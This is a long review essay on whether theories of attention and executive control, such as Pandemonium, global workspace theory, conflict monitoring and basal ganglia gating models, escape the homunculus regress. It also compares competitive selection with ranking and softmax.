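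Splitting the executive into smaller parts doesn't by itself remove the homunculus. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) reviews psychologists' attempts to do this. Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver had urged researchers to look for the very basic processes that make up control, under the slogan "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" Later studies divided the executive into at least three functions: switching between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibiting unwanted actions. Verbruggen and colleagues argue that these functions are too often homunculi themselves. Saying that somebody held back because of "response inhibition" only restates what the person did.

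Their example is the stop-signal task, in which people respond to a stimulus as fast as they can but must hold back when a tone sounds. Researchers estimate how long stopping takes and usually treat that time as the speed of an inhibition process. But success also depends on how quickly a person detects the tone and selects the response of stopping, so some of what looked like the work of a skilled inner inhibitor is ordinary hearing. This supports Monsell and Driver's strategy as much as it supports their critics, because the strategy works when researchers say what each part does rather than just naming it.

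### The director behind the scenes

Global workspace theory has kept a more visible executive. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) describes a theatre in which actors compete to reach a bright spot on a stage. A spotlight selects the most significant actors, and their messages go out to an audience of unconscious specialists. Other unconscious influences work behind the scenes, including a director, who stands for executive functions that make goal-guided decisions. Baars places these functions in the frontal cortex, where damage makes people less able to guide their actions by long-term goals.

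Baars, like Dennett and Kinsbourne, rejects the Cartesian theatre, but he keeps a director that could be the judge. This director has less power than its name suggests, because executive control works through the same scattered specialists as everything else. The director also receives each broadcast and uses it to adjust the next performance, so its instructions can depend on what has already won. This feedback doesn't explain how the director turns a broadcast into a good instruction.

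*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) compares workspace theory with the Common Model, a standard cognitive architecture that summarizes the components many researchers agree a humanlike mind must have. The paper's description of workspace theory still includes a director. In that description, modules compete for entry to the workspace, and a spotlight "driven by an executive function" selects which of the contents there become conscious.

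They then propose that the Common Model's cognitive cycle could direct the spotlight. About every 50 milliseconds in humans, procedural memory, which stores skills, responds to the contents of working memory by changing them. Planning and other complex behaviour come from long runs of these cycles, and the model has no separate planning module. This is real progress towards removing the director, because learned skills replace an agent with purposes. But procedural memory has access to everything in working memory, whereas the memory for facts has access to only one segment. One component therefore still has an overview, and a critic will ask how it acquired the right skills.

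The simplest judge in this literature is decades older than Baars's theatre. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) designed a pattern-recognition system made up of "demons", small programs that work in parallel. Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons perform calculations on it. Each cognitive demon weighs the results as evidence for one pattern and shrieks louder when the evidence is stronger. At the top, a decision demon "merely selects the loudest".

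The decision demon is a judge, but it does almost none of the difficult work. Selfridge could have removed it and let the cognitive demons silence one another until only the loudest remained. The machine would then have had no judge at the top, but the cognitive demons would still have recognized patterns by weighing the evidence. A critic who cares about where the intelligence lies would consider the change cosmetic.

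### Four places to look for the judge

Even in a competition with no decision demon, a judge could be in any of four places:

- the scoring rule, which gives each candidate its strength
- the rules of the arena, which fix who may compete, how the candidates affect each other and when the contest ends
- the process that trained the system
- the bias, which favours some candidates because of current goals

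All four parts affect which content wins, but that alone doesn't make any of them a homunculus, just as a doorbell's wiring affects whether it rings without deciding whether to admit visitors. A part is a homunculus only if it needs the ability that the theory is meant to explain, which is telling which content deserves attention.

A scoring rule would need that ability if the part that scored the friend's voice had to weigh the friend's claims against the stranger's. Defenders reply that scoring can be narrow, since a detector tuned to the friend's pitch can respond strongly to it without registering the stranger or the party. Similarly, each cognitive demon in Pandemonium assesses the evidence only for its own pattern.

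But people respond to more than pitch. A listener absorbed in one conversation may notice her own name in another. This is a problem for theories in which a filter blocks unattended speech to save effort, because blocking speech according to its meaning requires identifying the meaning first. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, calls this the "filter paradox". He suggests that the brain identifies all its input unconsciously and saves effort later, by not broadcasting most of it. Recognition then comes before selection, so no part of the brain has to attend to the name to recognise it. This removes the circularity from the account of attention, but it relies on very capable unconscious specialists whose own abilities need explaining.

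The rules of the competition would hide a judge if something adjusted them case by case to help the candidate that ought to win. Fixed rules can favour some candidates without a judge. The attentional blink network, for example, favours whatever arrives first, and no part of it evaluates whether the first arrival ought to win.

Verbruggen and colleagues describe a case where the rules do change. A person sees a packet of crisps and a carrot. Evidence for eating each one builds up, and the person eats whichever reaches its threshold first. A lower threshold for the carrot would make healthy choices more common, so a sceptic will ask what lowers it. Verbruggen and colleagues answer, in part, that the brain monitors outcomes and adjusts the process when they are poor. This adjustment could be very crude. A system that raised every threshold after a mistake would become more careful without any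 information about which option was better, though it would need some signal that a mistake had occurred.

That signal comes from training. Selfridge did not expect to know the ideal arrangement of demons in advance, so he proposed to guess reasonable weights and let the system improve them through adaptive changes. If a person has to tell the machine which answers were right, the judge is outside the machine. The objection would apply to a brain only if its training required an inner teacher that already knew which voice was worth hearing. Defenders reply that much of the teaching can come from the world, since a listener who misses what her friend said soon sees the friend's annoyance. Whether such feedback can produce good selection in general is a large, separate question, but training at least happens before the contest, so the teacher is not choosing the winner during it.

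Training can also change where selection happens. Baars describes experiments in which people search for a particular face in pictures of crowds. The face means nothing to them at first, and they look for it only because the experimenter asked. After many repetitions they no longer have to decide to look, and the face comes to mind by itself. A preference that began as a bias from a temporary goal has become part of how the system scores faces. Someone who studied only the finished skill would find no goal signal and might conclude there never was one.

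### Goals as the winners of earlier contests

The bias is the most likely place for a judge, because the bias has to suit the listener's current purposes. The objection would succeed if the source of the bias had to compare the voices during the contest and work out which one mattered. Defenders reply that it doesn't have to, because the source is a goal that won an earlier contest and has stayed in working memory since.

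Baars gives the most detailed version of this reply. He defines voluntary attention as conscious control of what becomes conscious, and admits that this may sound paradoxical. He explains that "we can be conscious of the next thing we want to be conscious of". Suppose that the thought of watching the news wins access to the workspace. The workspace broadcasts it, and the broadcast reaches specialists that turn the head and eyes towards the television. The thought has steered attention by the same route that any other conscious content uses, and no further part had to direct the process.

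When there are several things a person might attend to, Baars adds an "Options Context", which works like the list of files on a computer. It brings the options to consciousness. Specialists and existing goals then support one or another, and the option with the most support determines what becomes conscious next. His example is a child who has homework but wants to play outside. The idea of playing comes up automatically, while the idea of homework needs more support, perhaps from the thought of a parent's approval, which brings in a deeper goal. If homework wins, the child may become absorbed in it and stop feeling the struggle, but the contest starts again after the next break.

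This reply does stretch the regress out over time, and that makes a difference. In the original regress, no choice could ever take place, because each chooser would have to wait for the one inside it. In Baars's account, each contest depends only on earlier contests that have already finished, just as each birth in a family depends on earlier births. The chain can also stop, because some influences on it, such as hunger and sudden noises, never had to win a contest. Baars puts goals such as survival and social acceptance at the top of a hierarchy, where they change very slowly if at all.

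The circularity is harder to remove. If every contest in the series relied on a part that could already tell what mattered, the theory would assume that ability at each step without explaining it. At least two tasks remain after a goal wins, and either could require such a part.

One is translating a goal such as "listen to my friend" into a boost to sounds of a certain pitch from a certain direction. Baars says that a conscious goal recruits the specialists that can carry it out, as the thought of the news recruits the ones that move the eyes. This is plausible for familiar goals, because the specialists may have learned to respond to them. It is less clear what happens when the host asks a guest to listen for anybody who mentions the mayor. The guest can do this at once, without practice, so some process has to turn a new sentence into the right settings for hearing, and calling that process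 "recruitment" doesn't explain how it works.

The other job is deciding when to give up a goal. A goal that always strengthened whatever supported it would never be replaced, but one that any new competitor could displace would be useless. Baars recognises that a stray thought is dangerous to someone walking along a cliff edge, but that a mind that admitted only what its current goals favoured would miss information whose importance it had not yet learned.

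Baars deals with interruptions by ranking goals. Someone listening to a football match on the radio hears her own name because it activates a higher goal than the one keeping her attention on the match, and the higher goal disrupts the lower one. No part has to compare the name with the match, provided that the ranking is already in place. But Baars also insists that people can resist their habitual goals and even change them, so a fixed ranking cannot settle every case. He suggests that inner speech helps, as when the child silently repeats an instruction to get on with the homework. The repeated instruction could be another winner of an earlier competition. If so, the account is consistent, but it is difficult to say what behaviour would count against it.

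Experiments provide much stronger support for the defenders' claim that a content held in memory can bias a later contest than for their claim that goals are themselves selected by competition. Chelazzi and colleagues recorded extra firing while monkeys remembered a picture, which is good evidence for the first claim. But the monkeys had seen only one picture before the delay, chosen by the experimenter, and training had taught them what to do with it, so their goal did not have to compete with any other. In most laboratory studies of attention, the experimenter supplies the goal in this way. To test the second claim, an experimenter would have to let an animal choose between two targets before either appeared, then check whether cells tuned to each target became active and one group suppressed the other.

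## The view that a simple enough selector is harmless

Selfridge's decision demon is a judge, since it picks the loudest of the demons below it, but a circuit with a handful of parts could do this. Some psychologists and philosophers conclude that whether a system contains a judge matters less than both sides think. On their view, an inner selector is objectionable only if it has the full ability that the theory is supposed to explain, so a theory of attention can include any number of selectors if each can do far less than a person who attends.

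### Shrinking the homunculus

The psychologist Fred Attneave argued for this view in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). He thought that a regress threatens "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything", so a theorist who specifies some processes that happen outside the homunculus avoids the regress, even if the division of labour is crude. He even allowed a series of homunculi, one inside another, provided that each has some functions that the one inside it lacks.

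Suppose following a friend's voice at the party takes five jobs: separating the two voices, recognising the speakers, remembering whom to listen to, matching the voices against that memory, and turning one voice up. Once a theorist explains how the auditory system separates the voices, the homunculus has four jobs left, and explaining recognition leaves three. The series ends because each step removes a job, whereas in the original regress each inner listener had the same five jobs as the person.

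Attneave's own homunculi were very simple. He supposed that each behaviour has at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, based on activity in receptors and other neurons. A brain could then contain as many homunculi as it has coherent patterns of behaviour.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes a similar idea as a working method of artificial intelligence researchers. A programmer who wants a computer to understand something divides the task into smaller ones, such as recognising or ignoring an item, and imagines a specialist for each. The programmer then divides each specialist's task among stupider specialists, and stops when these only have to answer yes or no, or pick the larger of two numbers, because a machine can then replace them. Dennett concludes that if the program works, no homunculi remain in the theory.

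Given two candidates, a ranking module simply picks the larger of two numbers. By Dennett's test, it can therefore be a judge and still be harmless. But he also requires the theorist to break down any remaining executive until only unconscious workers are left, with no need for a supervisor. Also, a working program shows only that a task can be done without a homunculus, and the brain may do it differently.

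Dennett noticed that the more work earlier stages have done on a signal, the less clever its final user has to be. This is why the decision demon can be so stupid, and why a simple selector at the end of a process proves little until somebody has explained the earlier stages.

### Nizami's objection

Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that neither scheme works. Part of his case depends on defining a homunculus as having all the capacities of its host. He therefore accuses Attneave of ignoring what the word means by making the inner homunculi stupider. Attneave could accept the definition and stop calling these inner parts homunculi. Since they can't do everything the person does, the regress would never begin.

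Nizami also argues that nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities. If the innermost homunculus controls one function and the next one out is meant to control two, one of those two already belongs to the innermost, so the outer one controls only one. Nizami applies this reasoning at every level and concludes that the scheme is contradictory. But Attneave described just such an outer homunculus, which does one job and hands the rest inwards. In the party example, five layers do all five jobs by doing one each.

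He also objects that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons. But Attneave and Dennett need to nest only functions, as an army groups platoons into companies without putting soldiers inside one another. Nizami considers this comparison but thinks a chain of command cannot replace the original nesting, in which each homunculus depends on those inside it for its instructions. Attneave and Dennett, however, set out to remove that dependence.

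His more serious objection is about purpose and meaning. Even Dennett's stupidest homunculi "pick" a number or "say" yes, which are things people do. Nizami cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that nobody knows how to reduce the intentional, including purposes and conscious thoughts, to anything non-intentional. However many pieces a theorist divided the mind into, each would still be a tiny knower.

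Dennett has a good reply about selection. A pair of scales tips towards the heavier pan without wanting or knowing anything, and it "picks" the heavier object only figuratively. The reply is weaker when a theory needs some part to understand what the friend is saying. Margolis's argument is therefore a stronger objection to accounts of the audience than to accounts of the judge.

Nizami prefers to treat comparing and deciding as capacities that emerge from the activity of the brain's many neurons. Desimone and Duncan also call attention emergent, but they describe the interactions it emerges from. Nizami suggests that true emergence may be incomprehensible, and if so, calling attention emergent doesn't explain why one competitor wins.

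### Clark's receptionist

Stinson asks what the pupil in the arithmetic lesson did to switch from daydreaming to sums when the teacher demanded attention. This question is a good test of how much a simple selector could do. Clark suggests that some circuits give more neural resources to problems that other circuits have selected. He compares these allocating circuits to an uninformed receptionist who uses "dumb cues, questions, and routines" to decide which client sees which specialist, when and for how long.

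In the classroom, the teacher's command could be one of those cues. Circuits that process speech would recognise the command, other circuits would recognise the problem on the board as arithmetic, and the receptionist would direct resources to the circuits that do arithmetic. The receptionist would not have to understand speech, add numbers or pay attention to anything.

Clark expects a sceptic to reply that a brain full of dumb servants has nobody in charge. This leads to a dilemma. If the inner parts are powerful enough to direct attention, the theory assumes what it was meant to explain. If they aren't, the theory no longer includes executive attention.

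Clark thinks the dilemma is false because it assumes that everything inside a person is either a servant or a master. A person is made up of circuits, and some of them matter more than others to the deliberate control of attention. He points to models of schizophrenia in which damage to circuits that start and monitor willed actions impairs the person's control of attention, although those circuits never attended to anything themselves.

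This shows that a mechanism of executive attention need not contain a small person, but it leaves open which cues the receptionist uses. In a real clinic, somebody who understood medicine wrote the receptionist's list of questions, and Stinson could ask where the brain's list came from. To answer Stinson, a model must avoid the two faults she found in existing models, begging the question and leaving out the directing cause.

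### An executive that cannot add

In *The Central Executive System*, the philosopher Denis Buehler defends the more traditional idea of a central executive. He argues that psychologists are justified in positing one because its functions are specific and limited. The main ones are task switching, inhibition and maintaining working memory. Verbruggen and colleagues regard these same three functions as possible homunculi themselves.

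His example is a person who adds 123,145 and 224,187 in her head while looking at the neon signs on Hollywood Boulevard. The executive starts the addition, keeps the two numbers and the carried digits active, and suppresses the urge to read the advertisements. But it can't add, because adding takes a competence with numbers that belongs to other parts of her mind. The executive therefore lacks the ability it helps to explain.

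Buehler separates two complaints that are both called the "homunculus problem". One is that no such system exists, because no single brain region performs its function. The psychologist Alan Allport argued this in 1993, and Buehler agrees that the activity is widespread. However, later experiments suggest that the prefrontal cortex controls activity elsewhere in the brain. For example, when researchers cooled it in monkeys, activity fell in the inferior temporal cortex and the animals became worse at recalling items from working memory.

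Stinson objected that such evidence identifies a controller only if we already have reason to believe one exists. Buehler answers that behaviour gives us that reason, and that the brain evidence then suggests where to find the controller.

The other complaint is that an executive explains nothing because it is compatible with any result. Buehler replies with a study from 2000 in which Akira Miyake and colleagues chose three tasks for each of the three functions and analysed how people's scores varied together. The pattern fitted three distinguishable functions. Later work by Naomi Friedman and Miyake found that inhibition was not a single ability. Resisting a habitual response was closely related to resisting a distraction, but neither was related to resisting information that used to be relevant. This result counted against an earlier claim that one ability lay behind all three kinds of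 resistance. Evidence can therefore count against a claim about the executive, which would be impossible if the executive were a homunculus with unlimited powers.

Buehler's defence works better for arithmetic than for attention. An executive that can't add is harmless in a theory of adding. But something has to determine that the neon signs are irrelevant to the sum, and telling relevant from irrelevant things is much of what a theory of attention should explain. The same executive can therefore make a theory of attention circular. Statistics on how test scores vary together don't show how the brain distinguishes what is relevant. Buehler says that research on the executive has not yet produced fully successful mathematical models.

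### A monitor that only measures conflict

*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) addresses one narrow job of the executive, which is to detect when a situation calls for more control. Its account is easiest to follow in the Stroop task, where people see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. If the word "yellow" appears in red ink, the habit of reading interferes with the answer "red".

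The team added a monitoring unit to existing neural networks. *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* describes this unit as calculating how far incompatible responses are active at the same time. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activities of the two responses. If "red" is at 0.9 and "yellow" at 0.1, the conflict is 0.09. If they are at 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.30. Feedback from the monitor then adjusts control on later trials. High conflict strengthens the top-down signal for the task, so the ink colour has more influence.

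The monitor has no information about which answer is right. The conflict would still be 0.09 if "yellow" were at 0.9 and "red" at 0.1. The monitor therefore determines when to exert more control without a part that can judge the candidates, which makes it a good example of a discharged homunculus.

In one set of simulations, Botvinick and colleagues applied the measure of conflict to existing models of tasks that activate the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, to see whether conflict could account for the brain data. In another set, they connected the monitor to control and reproduced several patterns in human behaviour. But the modellers supplied the goal of naming the ink colour. The monitor can increase control to serve that goal, but it can't choose the goal or work out how to achieve it.

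Brain scans gave the proposal some support. In *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control*, cingulate activity related to conflict in the Stroop task predicted greater prefrontal activity and adjustments in behaviour. We would expect this if the cingulate were the monitor, but a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, tested whether the anterior cingulate is necessary. They studied 176 patients with damage to one side of the brain, at the front or further back, and gave them two minutes to name the ink colour of 112 colour words. Performance depended on areas at the side of the left frontal lobe and not on the anterior cingulate. The method could have detected an effect in the anterior cingulate, because it found one when the same group of patients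 listed words beginning with S.

These results are strong evidence that people can do the Stroop task without the anterior cingulate. They are weaker evidence about adjustments from one trial to the next, because every word on the sheet named a colour different from its ink, so the patients had no easy items after which control could decrease. The monitor could also be elsewhere in the brain, since the model doesn't require it to be in the anterior cingulate.

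Cipolotti and colleagues also think that a conflict monitor is circular, because whether two actions conflict depends on the person's goal. If someone means to type the last letter of "kilo", hitting "l" is no smaller an error than hitting "t", even though "l" is next to "o". To be useful to a controller, a conflict signal would have to reflect how every possible action relates to the goal, which is what the controller is supposed to work out.

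That argument would work against a monitor that had to measure conflict with the goal, but multiplying two activities doesn't require a goal. Because the monitor is so simple, it misses some mistakes. A person who confidently reads the word and ignores the ink gives a wrong answer but has a low conflict score. The monitoring of errors and outcomes that Verbruggen and colleagues describe could catch such a mistake.

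### Gates that learn from reward

The second model is more ambitious because it is meant to explain what gets into working memory and how those contents then direct behaviour. In *Making Working Memory Work*, O'Reilly (2003) complained that the usual executive is a homunculus with "magical and unexplained powers". In *Banishing the Homunculus*, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006) describe a network intended to replace that executive.

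They explain it with a task in which people see a series of numbers and letters. If the last number was 1, people should press the right-hand button when an A is followed by an X. If the last number was 2, they should press it when a B is followed by a Y. They should press the left-hand button for everything else that calls for a response, and other symbols may appear as distractors. People have to remember the number while the letters in memory change, so a single rule such as "store whatever is new" would fail.

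In the model, the prefrontal cortex stores items in separate groups of neurons called stripes. The basal ganglia control a gate for each stripe. "Go" neurons open the gate, which lets a new item in, while "NoGo" neurons work to keep it closed and so protect what is already there. A successful run goes like this:

| Item shown | Gates | Contents of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One stripe opens | 1 |
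| C (a distractor) | All stay closed | 1 |
| A | A second stripe opens | 1 and A |
| X | No further storage needed | 1 and A |

The X then combines with the stored 1 and A to trigger the right-hand button through a gate for movement that works the same way. *Cognitive Control*, an essay on the philosophy site Brains, points out that a gate for movement lets an animal consider an action without carrying it out. Gates for memory extend this arrangement to goals and plans.

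The gates in this network learn from reward. If a modeller had set them by hand, the intelligence would have come from the modeller. A rise in simulated dopamine after a good result strengthens the Go connections that were active, and a fall after a bad one strengthens the NoGo connections. Storing the 1 brings no benefit until an A and an X have arrived. The network can still learn to store it because the dopamine signal gradually comes to occur at the start of a stimulus that predicts reward. At first the network stores the 1 by chance. When this leads to reward often enough, the 1 itself sets off the dopamine signal, at the right moment to strengthen the gate that stores it.

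No gate in the trained network contains the rules of the task. Each opens or stays closed depending on the current input, the contents of memory and the strengths of its connections. The gates select what to remember, so each is a kind of judge, but none can do the task alone. This arrangement comes close to the receptionist that Clark described, except that a history of rewards replaces the person who wrote the list of questions. It also seems to avoid both of Stinson's complaints, since the stored items do direct later processing and no part begins with the ability to direct it well.

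The network learned the number-and-letter task by trial and error. Hazy and colleagues also built a version for many tasks, which could do the Stroop task and a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. It reproduced basic features of human performance, such as slower naming of the ink color when the word names a different color. The researchers had not yet tested it in detail or trained it on all the tasks they planned.

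Evidence from patients supports the claim that dopamine trains Go and NoGo responses. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine, so the theory predicts that untreated patients will learn well from bad outcomes and poorly from good ones, and that medication will reverse this. Michael Frank and colleagues found this pattern in 2004. Their finding does not support every detail of how the model stores and updates its memories.

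Some of the intelligence in the larger model still comes from outside. Its inputs include a label for the current task and can include explicit signals to store, ignore or recall an item. The programmers also used a shortcut for inhibition, an algorithm that limits how many units in a layer can be active at once. If Attneave and Dennett are right, the shortcut is harmless because choosing the most active units takes no understanding. The signals to store or ignore an item matter more, because the gates were supposed to learn what to store.

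The main gap is in how new tasks are learned. Monkeys need months of training to learn one of these laboratory tasks, while people need a few sentences of instruction and some practice. Hazy and colleagues admit that neural networks had been closer to monkeys than to people, or even worse than monkeys. They suggest that people spend years learning simple operations, such as naming and matching, and can then combine them quickly when somebody describes a new task.

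They took some encouragement from an earlier network. The researchers trained it on several tasks but used only some of the stimuli, for example 30%, in each task. It could then perform a task on stimuli that had appeared only in other tasks, provided it had a prefrontal layer with working gates. This is real generalisation, but it falls well short of what a guest does who hears "listen for anyone who mentions the mayor" and immediately follows the instruction.

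Later models have extended the approach without closing that gap. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank (2024) used reward learning to train a model of the same circuit to manage its limited storage, and its performance resembled that of people. The gates in this model also learn from reward which policy works, but following a new instruction requires the right settings before any reward has arrived.

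### Attending as something a whole person does

Some philosophers would reject all these models as accounts of attending, however simple their parts. On the stronger reading of Stinson, only a whole person can direct attention. In Clark's example, parts of a bride's brain play a role when she says "I do", but no part of her brain gets married. Similarly, directing attention involves knowing and deciding what to attend to, and only agents know and decide things.

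The philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings gives the person an even larger role. In "The Subject of Attention" (2012), she defines attention as mental selection under the control of a subject, and in *The Attending Mind* (2020) she argues that the subject is a real whole that emerges from its parts and can influence them. If she is right, competition between two voices that was resolved without the listener's control would be selection but not attention.

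Cipolotti and colleagues give a different argument for looking at the whole. A learning system, they argue, can learn whether a choice was correct only from the consequences. A controller inside the system has no other source of that information, so it can't learn to direct the other parts independently of them. Every part has to learn from the final result, and control belongs to the system as a whole. They add that large language models produce complex, flexible dialogue without a separate controller or a detector that activates one.

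This is a good argument against an executive that knows better than the parts it controls. It is less of a problem for the gating model, whose gates, like everything else, learn from the results of behaviour. Those gates control what memory stores only in the sense that a valve controls the flow of water.

Buehler's comparison with digestion supports Clark's reply that circuits can help make up an act without performing it. A person digests her lunch, but her stomach and intestines do the detailed work, and attributing digestion to her doesn't imply that it has no mechanism. Similarly, she adds the numbers, while the executive, not she, suppresses irrelevant memories. Buehler concedes that some events, such as deliberately changing goals, seem to belong to both the person and the system, and that he has no principled way to say when this happens.

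Hirstein (2011), in *The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self*, goes further and identifies the self with the whole set of executive processes. He argues that we are aware of what these processes produce but not of the processes themselves, so we tend to credit all of them to a single inner being, the homunculus. On this account, something in the brain does plan, compare and decide, but it is a collection of processes with different jobs.

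Jennings could answer that a collection of processes is not yet a subject. She would then have to say what the subject adds. If its influence on the two voices is activity in the listener's brain, neuroscientists can study that activity as a source of top-down bias. If its influence is something more, we need evidence that the known circuits leave part of the listener's behaviour unexplained. Without that evidence, the disagreement is about which processes deserve the name "attention", and the whole-agent view gives no reason to prefer a competition to a judge.

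Clark does think one deep problem remains. He quotes a novel in which a man called Evers does not want to think about losing his skin, but "His mind made him." If people are made of their circuits, it is puzzling how they can sometimes feel in control of their thoughts and sometimes feel controlled by them. A competition theorist might say that the listener is in control when one of her own goals supplies the bias, and not when a sudden noise captures her attention. But Evers's unwanted thought came from his own mind, so the theorist would also have to explain why some biases in a person's brain count as that person's goals and others do not.

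## Whether a competition differs from a ranking

A competition and a ranking don't always give the same result, although both picked the friend when the friend's voice started at 7 and the stranger's at 5. If they always agreed, a critic could call the competition a ranking under another name and say that the theorist had only divided the judge's work among more units. Two competing units are enough to show when the results differ.

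### Maximum, softmax and mutual inhibition

Suppose two candidates have scores of 1.0 and 0.9. A ranking module that passes on a single candidate goes through the scores, keeps track of the largest so far, and forwards the candidate with that score. Here it forwards only the first candidate, and it would do the same if that candidate's score were 0.901. Previous lists don't affect the result, because the module starts afresh with each one.

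Softmax gives every candidate a share. The share of candidate *i* is

exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / [exp(*s*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ / *T*)]

where *s*ᵢ is its score and *T*, the temperature, sets how sharply the formula favours the highest score. At a temperature of 1, our two candidates get 52% and 48%. At 0.1 they get 73% and 27%, and at 0.01 the first gets more than 99.99%. Softmax therefore approaches the maximum as the temperature falls. A proof in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a temperature that is low enough, which depends on the gap between the top two scores and on the number of candidates. With a gap of 0.1, a temperature of about 0.022 brings two candidates within one percentage point of all or nothing. A hundred candidates need about 0.011.

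At a fixed temperature, though, every candidate's softmax share shrinks towards zero as more candidates are added, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. At a temperature of 0.1, a leader scoring 1.0 gets 73% against one rival scoring 0.9 but under 3% against 99 such rivals, whereas a procedure that takes the maximum would select the leader in both cases. The team also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp for sets of that size but spread out as the sets grew.

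Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so something has to compute that sum, even though no step compares one score with another. Brain circuits can do something similar through divisive normalisation, which divides each cell's response by the pooled activity of a group of cells. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) points out that the brain's version raises activity to a power, whereas softmax uses an exponential.

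In mutual inhibition, the candidates act on each other over time. Let two units have activities *x*₁ and *x*₂, each obeying

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + max(0, *I*ᵢ − *w* *x*ⱼ)

Here *I*ᵢ is the unit's input, which serves as its score, *x*ⱼ is the other unit's activity, and *w* is the strength of the inhibition. Each unit's activity moves continuously towards a target, which is its own input minus *w* times the other unit's activity, or zero if that is negative. If the target stayed fixed, the activity would cover about 63% of the distance to it in one unit of time.

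### When the weaker unit wins

With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, the outcome depends on *w*:

| Strength of inhibition (*w*) | Where the contest settles |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Both units stay active, the stronger one more so |
| From 0.9 to about 1.11 | The stronger unit wins from any starting point |
| Above about 1.11 | Either unit can win, depending on how active each was at the start |

At *w* = 0.5, for example, the units settle at about 0.73 and 0.53. This is a compromise rather than a selection, similar to what softmax gives at a high temperature. In the narrow middle band, the results of the competition are indistinguishable from those of a ranking.

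At *w* = 1.5, the two procedures can select different units. If both units start from rest, the stronger one rises to 1.0 and silences the other, which matches the ranking. But if the weaker unit is already active at 0.9 when the stronger input arrives, the stronger unit's target is 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.9, which is negative, so it stays at zero. It would need an input above 1.35 to become active, whereas a ranking module would switch to the higher score at once. Even when both units begin at low activity, a head start of a little over 0.2 is enough for the weaker unit to win.

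At the party, this would be a listener who stays in her conversation even though a slightly more interesting one has started behind her. The attentional blink network that Maia and Cleeremans describe depends on its history in the same way.

A competition also takes time, and it takes longer when the inputs are close. Starting from rest with *w* = 1.5, the stronger unit takes about 2.3 units of time to cut the weaker unit's target to zero, or about 6.6 if the inputs are 1.0 and 0.99. The definition of a maximum includes no such delay, although a physical comparator might also be slower when its inputs are close.

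The contest can also fail in ways that a ranking cannot. In *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*, Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2018) study the same equation with any number of units. With two units and equal inputs, either can win alone when inhibition in both directions is stronger than 1, and both stay active when it is weaker. If the two units in every pair inhibit each other equally, the network almost always settles. If they don't, it may cycle for ever or behave chaotically. Their rules imply that three units with equal inputs, arranged in a ring, may never settle if each inhibits one neighbour strongly and the other weakly. A ranking module might break the tie arbitrarily, but it would not cycle.

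These results hold for more than one choice of equation. *Invariance of Competition Outcomes in Hypergraph Competitive Dynamics* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses equations from ecology, in which a unit grows in proportion to its current activity. When units inhibit their rivals more strongly than themselves, a single unit wins, but not necessarily the one with the highest input. When they inhibit rivals less strongly, several may survive. When the two strengths are exactly equal, the unit with the highest input wins, provided every unit starts at least slightly active. Even a rival that starts a hundred times as active, but with an input 0.1 lower, falls behind after about 46 units of time. So a competition can reach the same final result as a perfect ranking without any component that ranks the inputs.

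But a theorist cannot infer a competition just because the weaker candidate sometimes stays selected. A ranking module could produce the same result by multiplying the current winner's score by 1.5 before comparing. A challenger to a winner on 0.9 would then need more than 1.35, exactly as in the contest with *w* = 1.5. Engineers have good reason to build in such a bonus, because a selector without one may keep switching between two closely matched options. Without the bonus, an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty would take a bite, become slightly less hungry, go to drink, and come straight back. If a choice depends on which candidate was already winning, that therefore rules out only a ranking without such a bonus.

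### The engineering case for a central switch

Some neuroscientists think that a brain with many competing systems ought to have a central selector. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) give the best-known statement of this view in *The basal ganglia*. They consider an animal whose systems for feeding, drinking and escape all need the same muscles. If each system can inhibit every other, the selection of one behaviour emerges from the network without a central switch. But this design needs *n*(*n* − 1) inhibitory links for *n* competitors, while a central switch needs only 2*n* links, one from each competitor and one back. With 100 competitors, the first design needs 9,900 links and the second needs 200. Adding one more competitor takes another 200 links in the first design and two in the second.

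A switch saves links only when there are more than three competitors. Two competitors need two links without a switch and four with one, and three need six either way. This fits Prescott's (2007) comparison of nervous systems across the animal kingdom in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*. The moon jellyfish has one nerve net for swimming and another for feeding, and excitation in the feeding net can inhibit the swimming rhythm. Jellyfish largely lack parts that specialise in selection. Prescott suggests that as vertebrate brains grew, the resources that connections require may have forced the evolution of central parts for selection.

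Redgrave and colleagues add an argument from modularity. If selection emerges from the whole network, a change made to improve one behaviour may upset the choice among all of them. A separate selector lets each behaviour change independently. They expect much selection to be distributed, but they think that widely separated systems need a common selector, and they propose that this is the basal ganglia.

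Krauzlis and his colleagues place a competition that needs no homunculus in this same structure. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition that accounts for human behavior* gives a third description. In its simulation of how people recognise pairs of words they have studied, connections from the cortex compute how well each possible action suits the current situation, and the basal ganglia "selects the highest-ranked action".

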